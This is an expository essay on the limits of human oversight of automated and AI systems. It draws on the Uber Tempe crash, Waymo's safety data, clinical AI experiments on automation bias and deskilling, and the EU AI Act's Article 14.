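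The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it may overstate the system's performance, but a British track test with a dummy also suggested that the system would have helped.

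With both kinds of emergency braking restricted or off, Uber was relying on Vasquez. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

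Until autumn 2017, Uber sent out two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB considered the second person a layer of safety and a reminder to the driver of her duties. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, their checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

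The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency (inadequate monitoring of a system that seems to work), and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as factors.

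Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). According to ABC15, a local television station, the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Prosecutors had announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

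### Why watching is harder than driving

Hiring a different driver might not have solved Uber's problem. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives reasons to expect trouble even when conscientious people monitor automated systems. The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft, but much of its argument also applies to a test car.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which was also Licklider's complaint about "semi-automatic" systems. Usually this means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Taking over requires skill and knowledge of how the process behaves, and both fade without practice. A fault is also likely to need unusual actions, so the operator has to be better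 than average despite being out of practice. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

The operator also needs to know what is happening now. People who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on minimal information. A driver can assess a road much faster, but even a few seconds may be too long. Earlier on the same trip, the car had alerted Vasquez that the automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She might have reacted faster in an emergency, but if she had taken three seconds again, an alert at the start of the suppressed second would have come too late.

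Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can't watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The NTSB adds that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

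Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster and takes more into account, the operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should settle a disagreement with the machine. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

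The Tempe crash supports only part of this argument. It best illustrates complacency after months in which watching had seldom seemed necessary. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of such complacency, and the 18 earlier phone violations suggest that Vasquez was not unusual. Her attention did not fade gradually over half an hour, since the show was already streaming when the car reached the public road. There is also no sign that she had lost the skill to drive, because the NTSB ruled out a lack of driving experience or of knowledge about the system. Medicine offers better evidence of skill loss. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, whose users also suffer from approval fatigue.

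### Who absorbs the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission described wider problems, including confusing controls, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators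 made it worse, but she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and neglected the maintenance.

Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash, but the concept fits it less neatly. Vasquez had a clear view and working brakes, and would have had enough time to react if she had been watching. In the terms used by Sterz and her colleagues, she had causal power and could have gained the relevant knowledge by looking up. Whether she had self-control is open to dispute. A driver who drifts off after hours of monotony has arguably lost it, but Vasquez chose to stream a show before the drive began. It is therefore hard to argue that she was blamed without having had effective control, but easier to argue that she was blamed too much, because Uber had chosen the delay, disabled the Volvo's emergency braking, removed her colleague and left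 the recordings unwatched.

How people divide the blame also affects what they fix. Punishing Vasquez did nothing to improve the next car, but Uber did change its system. It removed the one-second delay, kept the Volvo's emergency braking active and stopped the software from discarding a person's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts the car and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. A human check may well work better with this support, but it is no longer as cheap as a single safety driver appeared to be.

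### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

If a safety driver is such an uncertain safeguard, the car may do as well without one. The best evidence comes from Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, these taxis had driven about 271 million miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with Waymo's estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed.

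The first percentage corresponds to 55 fewer serious crashes, since human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about three. Chance could have affected such a small count, but even six crashes would have been 90 per cent below the human figure. Airbag crashes were more common, with about 435 expected for human drivers and 78 for Waymo. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since there is only a little over one per 100 million miles driven on American roads.

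A 2025 peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. The pedestrian figure is the most relevant to a case like Tempe. These comparisons count all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

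There are still reasons for caution. Waymo produces the running comparison itself, and *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. A sober driver in a new car with automatic emergency braking would be harder to beat. The figures also come from one company in areas it selected, so they aren't evidence of how safe its competitors' cars are or how its own would handle a snowstorm in the mountains.

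A more important limitation here is that Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, whereas a test of the safety driver would compare the same cars with and without one. The data show that a car with nobody at the wheel can do much better than average drivers, but not whether a safety driver would have prevented some of the remaining crashes. With about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, a safety driver would have few to prevent and might cause others by intervening wrongly. Waymo also used safety drivers for years before removing them, so its record does not show that a developer can skip that stage.

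Waymo says its cars can still request help from remote staff when they meet something unclear, such as a blocked lane at a building site. The staff answer the car's question or suggest a path, but the software keeps control of the car and can reject the suggestion. Remote staff can help because the car can usually wait for an answer, but they can't help when a pedestrian steps into the road a second before impact. They can also handle only so many requests at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights at the same time, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked streets. The crash figures cover the whole service, including remote help, so they can't show how much these staff contribute to its safety.

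Bainbridge had proposed a similar division of work. If shutting a process down is simple and cheap, she wrote, it should shut down automatically. If people have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can manage the shutdown. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, however much it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process. A taxi is easier to automate than an aircraft in this respect, because it can usually stop.

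### Limits set in advance

People who can't supervise every moment can still decide beforehand what the machine may do. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argues that slowing an AI system to human speed often defeats the purpose of using it. He suggests that people instead set a safety envelope, a range of behaviour within which the system may act without approval.

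Manheim's model for this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. One rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the car in front to be able to stop even if that car brakes as hard as is physically possible. In simplified form,

minimum gap = v × t + v² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, t its reaction time and b the braking it can count on, while u is the speed of the car in front and B its hardest possible braking. The first two terms are the distance the rear car needs to react and stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If both travel at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, b at 5 m/s² and B at 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 10 + 40 − 25 = 25 metres. The software may drive however it likes as long as it respects this and the other rules.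 If every car does so, one can prove that they will never collide.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If worn tyres reduce b to 4 m/s², the car needs 35 metres to stop, and a gap of 25 metres is no longer safe. The car must also perceive its surroundings correctly. In Tempe, the software placed Herzberg outside the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, so a rule about keeping clear of objects in the path would not have applied to her until then. An emergency brake with its own sensors might have caught the error, which is a good reason to keep the limit separate from the system it restrains.

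Outside driving, people often don't understand a system well enough to prove anything about it. They can then use a cruder limit, such as the circuit breakers that restrict price movements on financial markets. Circuit breakers work without a model of why prices are moving, but they guarantee much less, because a lot can go wrong before a price reaches its limit.

Manheim's dynamic safety envelope lies between the two. Software watches for unusual behaviour, and people review what it finds and adjust the limits at their own pace. His example is a system that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An attacker might feed it misleading messages until it learns to ban the attacker's opponents. A statistical test could detect the change in the pattern of messages, and the system could then stop, or exclude the new data from its training, until someone had looked at it. A regulator or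 an industry body, rather than the company running the system, could control the limits. In 2018 Manheim knew of no such system and called the idea essentially a stop-gap.

Uber had set limits on its test cars. They drove only on mapped routes, at no more than 45 mph, and stayed off the road in heavy rain and snow. Engineers had also had plenty of time to think when they chose the cap on braking and the one-second delay, yet those limits left the car unable to brake hard for Herzberg. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. This was human oversight at roughly the pace Manheim recommends, but Uber adopted it only because Herzberg had died.

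A safety envelope works only if people can identify the dangerous behaviour in advance, some measurement will reveal it before the harm occurs, and the system can do something safe while they deliberate. Driving meets these conditions fairly well, because the main dangers are collisions and a car can usually slow down or stop. Manheim confines his proposal to systems with a narrow, well-defined task. An agent that sends messages, moves money and changes software can do harm in many more ways, and whoever sets its limits has to think of them beforehand.

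## Doctors working with AI

Doctors who check an AI system's advice seem better placed to catch mistakes than a safety driver. A radiologist has trained for years to read X-rays, can look again at an unclear one, and decides before anyone treats the patient. According to BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone uses them. Many experiments have compared doctors with and without AI, and a few have tested the AI alone.

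### Better than the doctor, or better than either

Researchers call it human augmentation when a person working with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair also does better than the AI alone. A hospital that reads "AI improves doctors' accuracy" learns about augmentation, but not whether doctors using the AI are more accurate than the AI alone.

Doctors working with AI can do worse than the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six difficult written cases. Some could use only the usual reference works, while others could also use GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. The median score was 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have asked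 it the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

Studies like this one measure different things on different scales, so researchers convert each result into an effect size before pooling them. A common one is Hedges' g:

g = (mean score of the pair − mean score of the comparison) / standard deviation

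with a slight correction for small samples. If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. For augmentation, the comparison is the person alone. For synergy, it is whichever of the two did better alone, so a negative g means that leaving one of them out would have given better results.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When the human was better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), even though the people in these pairs gained more than average over working alone (g = 0.74).

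One team of researchers produced both results with the same experimental design and an AI that was equally accurate at both tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't. This is the manager's problem from the chess simulations, with the weaker player as manager. As in chess, a reviewer who improves the results of today's system could worsen those of a better successor.

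Most of those experiments used older, simpler AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. They built AI agents that search for new papers, extract the numbers and update the averages on a schedule. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, hardly any of them in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was again clear, with a g of 0.53 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. For these, the g for synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), which means that, on average, people working with the newer AI still did worse than the better of the two alone.

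Neither average is much of a guide to results at a particular hospital, because over 90 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Leaving out the eight most unusual of the 54 experiments on synergy shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. Researchers who test the AI alone may also study different tasks from those who don't. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the person alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished.

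AI agents read the papers and may have misread some. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, in what they call a sanity check. An agent built on a rival company's model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, though both models could have made some of the same errors.

A more basic limit of these experiments is that they mostly measure average performance, which is not the same as safety. A doctor who makes ten harmless recommendations worse but stops one that would have killed a patient may well be worth having, even if the average falls. Judging a doctor as a safeguard requires looking at what happens when the AI is wrong.

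### When the AI starts to fail

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, deliberately made an AI system fail. They recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The instructions said that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90 per cent were right in the first block of ten, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

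Participants classified 81 per cent of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58 per cent in the last. In the first block, only one of the AI's ten recommendations was wrong, so participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. The average participant must have overruled between one and two correct recommendations. From the second block on, the participants did better than the AI because they rejected some of its mistakes, but worse than participants did without AI.

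In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they rejected its recommendation. They did so 58 per cent of the time, which is therefore their rate of detecting its errors. Anyone who had realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100 per cent by giving the opposite answer every time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

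Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. The idea is that people who have already committed to a view will treat the AI's answer as new evidence instead of a starting point. Here it did not help overall, and in the last block this group got 52 per cent correct, against 65 per cent for the other group. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed, so they must have given up a good number of correct answers after seeing its advice.

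Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. This was less foolish than it looks. Suppose a doctor is right about 80 per cent of heart sounds and believes that the AI is right about 96 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the AI will be right

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

of the time, so the doctor should usually give in. If the AI's real accuracy has dropped to 60 per cent, the doctor is right in 73 per cent of disagreements and should usually stand firm. The right policy depends on a number that the participants had only from the instructions, and the procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe included no feedback from which to correct it. Forming a view first gives a doctor something to compare with the AI's answer, but not a way of finding out which of the two is wrong.

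The experiment has limits. The blocks always came in the same order, and the AI deteriorated much faster than a real product probably would. The mismatched pictures in the last block may have confused people as well as warned them. Each group had only 24 people, so the poor result for cognitive forcing needs repeating before anyone concludes that the method does harm. But the participants worked in a quiet room without patients waiting, and a busy ward is unlikely to have made the failure easier to notice.

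Sánchez reports several other experiments that found the same automation bias. In one, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect, but it was still large. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than in clinical use, so the experiment is better evidence that radiologists can be misled than of how often they are.

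People also miss what the machine fails to flag. When ten British breast-screening readers examined cases with and without AI prompts, their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them. Training does not guarantee protection either. In another trial, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those given deliberately wrong advice still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course reduced the effect. In a further experiment, physicians did about equally badly when the same wrong advice was attributed to a human expert, so AI may not be the whole cause.

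Doctors can't detect some AI failures from individual cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its predictions with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Doctors see such alerts one patient at a time, so they can't work out an error rate, but a hospital or manufacturer can by comparing thousands of predictions with what later happened. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want these organisations to share responsibility for spotting malfunctions. Making doctors review every case doesn't replace this monitoring.

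### Why breast screening went well

The best evidence in favour of doctors working with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists still made the decisions, but they could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious spots on the image.

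*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The table also includes the detection rate from an earlier analysis of the same women.

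| Outcome | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and the radiologists did 44 per cent less reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) with AI against 93 with double reading. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, but the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to show only that the rate with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher,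 and it did.

The way the trial divided the work probably explains much of this success. The AI mostly decided which examinations should get a second radiologist. It could not clear a woman by itself, because at least one radiologist looked at every image. If it gave a low score to a woman with cancer, one radiologist still read her images, but a second did not. Coverage therefore stayed complete, while the extra attention went to the cases most likely to need it. A 44 per cent reduction means about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, so most examinations had only one.

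The marks on the image were also easy to check. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge it, whereas a physician who receives a complete diagnosis from GPT-4 has to repeat most of the reasoning to see whether it is right. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors find things in images but did not help them with open-ended cases. The explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly yet.

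The two meta-analyses give some support to the idea of dividing a task between people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI did different parts of the task showed more augmentation and more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, since such experiments may differ in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had set this division in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to be strong evidence.

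MASAI can't show which feature mattered, because mammograms in the AI group came with both the risk scores and the marks. It also had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone. The trial therefore shows that AI improved a screening programme run by radiologists, but not how much the radiologists improved on the AI. It covered one country and one AI product, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the discovery of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis matters when a programme finds 29 per cent more cancers.

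The single readers in MASAI were also exposed to automation bias, since they could see the AI's results. The trial's results suggest that this did not outweigh the benefits. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another option for screening programmes concerned about this bias. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI cannot influence the first two readings in this arrangement, but two radiologists must still read every examination.

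### Colonoscopy without the AI

All these results concern doctors who are using the AI. A hospital that counts on its doctors as a safeguard also needs them to perform well when the AI is unavailable or wrong, possibly after years of working with it.

The evidence on doctors working with AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. AI that marks suspicious spots on the live video can raise the detection rate. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, the rate was 54.8 per cent with AI and 40.4 per cent without.

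Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI once its use had become routine. They compared unaided examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

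The drop may have a cause other than deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues observed the centres without assigning anything at random, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may have hurried or paid less attention when the AI was off, without having lost any ability. Three months of data also can't show whether the effect would last, grow or disappear after a few weeks of practice.

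Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, collect the objections that other researchers have published. The two groups of patients differed in characteristics that affect detection. The study did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they pulled the camera back, so nobody can tell whether they were hurrying. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become worse at finding them. (A study of this size could have missed a modest fall in either.)

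Not every tool that takes over a mental task weakens the user. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics. But a calculator leaves the pupil to decide what to calculate, whereas colonoscopy software takes over the skill in question, noticing abnormalities. Pilots may be a closer comparison. Those who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control fairly well but lose more of the thinking that flying by hand requires.

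The drop in Poland is therefore worth investigating, but it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen elsewhere. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine similar patients without it and record how long each examination takes. Until someone does this, a hospital can't assume either that its doctors' skills are fading or that those skills are unaffected.

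### How a better checker can weaken the fallback

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose the skills they need to take over. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) add that an organisation may still choose to let these skills go, even when it knows this and pays for every error itself. The better its automated checker, the more of these skills it will let go.

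They model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that occasionally stops working. The same reasoning would apply to a radiology department whose AI goes offline or meets images from a new scanner that it can't handle. How well staff and checker together can tell bad work from good depends on a quantity from signal detection theory called d′ ("d-prime"). In the model, its square is a simple sum:

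d′² = baseline + human expertise + checker

The baseline in the model is 0.25, which represents what people without special training can see. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of good work, the share of errors it detects is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Skill costs money to maintain, because staff have to train, or do by hand what the machine could do faster. Its value depends on how good the checker is. Raising staff expertise from 2 to 3 increases detection from about 68 to 76 per cent when a weak checker contributes 2.25. With a strong checker that contributes 16, detection is already above 99.5 per cent and rises by about a tenth of a percentage point. The extra skill still helps on days when the checker is down, but those are rare, so the organisation with the strong checker spends much less on it.

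After a long period without interruptions, the two organisations look like this:

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Human expertise | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| After 5 periods without it | 77.1% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods without it | 77.8% | 71.5% |

With the stronger checker, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is 4.09 and detection is 99.3 per cent. When the checker fails, d′² falls to 0.73 and d′ to 0.85. The staff then find 21.5 per cent of the errors, not much better than the 12.6 per cent that untrained people would find.

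Over a long period that includes the interruptions, the organisation with the stronger checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, while the other misses 15 per cent. A hospital that wants the fewest missed diagnoses overall should therefore prefer the better AI and accept that its doctors will be poor substitutes for it. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the stronger checker misses 41 per cent of errors on average, against 23 per cent for the other. This is a problem if the hospital has told its patients or its regulator that the doctors will take over when the AI fails.

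When the software is interrupted, staff can catch more errors by flagging more work as suspect. If they accept false alarms on 20 per cent of good work instead of 5, their detection rate at the start of the interruption rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. Many decisions can also wait until the software works again. A screening mammogram can wait a week, so the staff's ability to work without the software hardly matters, but a patient with a suspected stroke can't wait for anyone to retrain. Retraining is slow even when everybody agrees on it. If staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, they must begin with 1.37 times the skill they need to have enough until the training takes effect.

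These numbers all come from a simulation, so they illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real hospital. The mechanism also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools make expertise more valuable because only an expert can interpret what they show, and improving such a tool could lead an employer to train people more. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation can test which kind of tool it has by seeing whether skilled staff gain more from it than unskilled staff do.

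The model optimistically assumes that people know when the checker has failed, so they stop relying on it and start rebuilding their skills at once. In the heart-sound experiment, only one participant in eight said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. This matters a great deal in medicine because doctors who don't notice a failure will keep following the advice, and an expert who defers to a broken system detects no more than a novice who does the same. Keeping up skills is therefore of limited use unless somebody also tests the AI regularly on new cases with known answers.

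### Required practice

The obvious remedy is to make people practise without the machine, and two industries have rules for this. To fly passengers, an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Licensed operators of nuclear reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

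In Gan and Gan's model, a rule of this kind adds fairly little cost. Suppose a regulator requires staff to have enough skill to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker is down. The organisation with the weaker checker already has that skill, so it pays nothing extra. The organisation with the stronger checker pays about 15 per cent more, but its total costs are still less than half of the other's. On these assumptions, a very good machine with compulsory practice costs less than a mediocre machine that keeps people skilled because they have to help it.

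Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters more than total experience. In a simulator study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was the better predictor of how well they flew a manual landing approach. But a rule helps only if somebody checks that people follow it. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots did so.

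No one knows how much practice doctors would need. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) use a mathematical model in which unused abilities decay. They predict that doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI would preserve 92 per cent more human capability than their baseline, in which AI is unavailable only 5 per cent of the time because of failures. For medicine, however, they set the speed of decay by assuming that the whole decline in the Polish study was loss of skill. Because this relies on a single contested number, the prediction is at most a reason to try doing about 20 per cent of tasks without AI and measure what happens.

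Medicine also differs from flight simulation in that practice may harm patients. If AI raises adenoma detection from 40 to 55 per cent, as in the randomised trial, then for every 100 colonoscopies that doctors perform without it to stay in practice, about 14 fewer patients will have an adenoma found. Hospitals can avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations or simulators, provided that the exercises include the range of cases seen in ordinary work.

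Doctors could also record their own view before the AI's answer appears. Every patient would still benefit from the AI, and the doctor would keep making unaided judgements all day. This is the same cognitive forcing that failed to help in the heart-sound experiment, but it may be more useful as practice than as a defence against bad advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help preserve diagnostic skill but make diagnosis slower, though they did not test this. It would work for a mammogram or a heart sound, but it is harder to see how it could work in a live colonoscopy, where the doctor would have to inspect everything twice.

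Counting hours of practice is a poor way to tell whether the practice works. Gan and Gan recommend testing people without the AI on cases with known answers, including planted errors, and counting false alarms as well as misses so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could distinguish staff who catch 50% of the errors from staff who catch 90%. It would be too coarse to show the skill lost in a single period, so a hospital would have to keep testing for a long time, or pool the results of many doctors, to detect a decline.

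## The human oversight article of the EU AI Act

Human oversight of many AI systems is about to become a legal duty in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets out what this involves. For most systems, it requires less than keeping a human in the loop, although people often summarise it that way.

### What the law requires

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems used for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Others are parts of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

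According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. It covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

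The system must also enable the reviewer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table matches them with the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed.

| The reviewer must be able to | Condition this serves |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Self-control, in part |
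| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Causal power |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Causal power |

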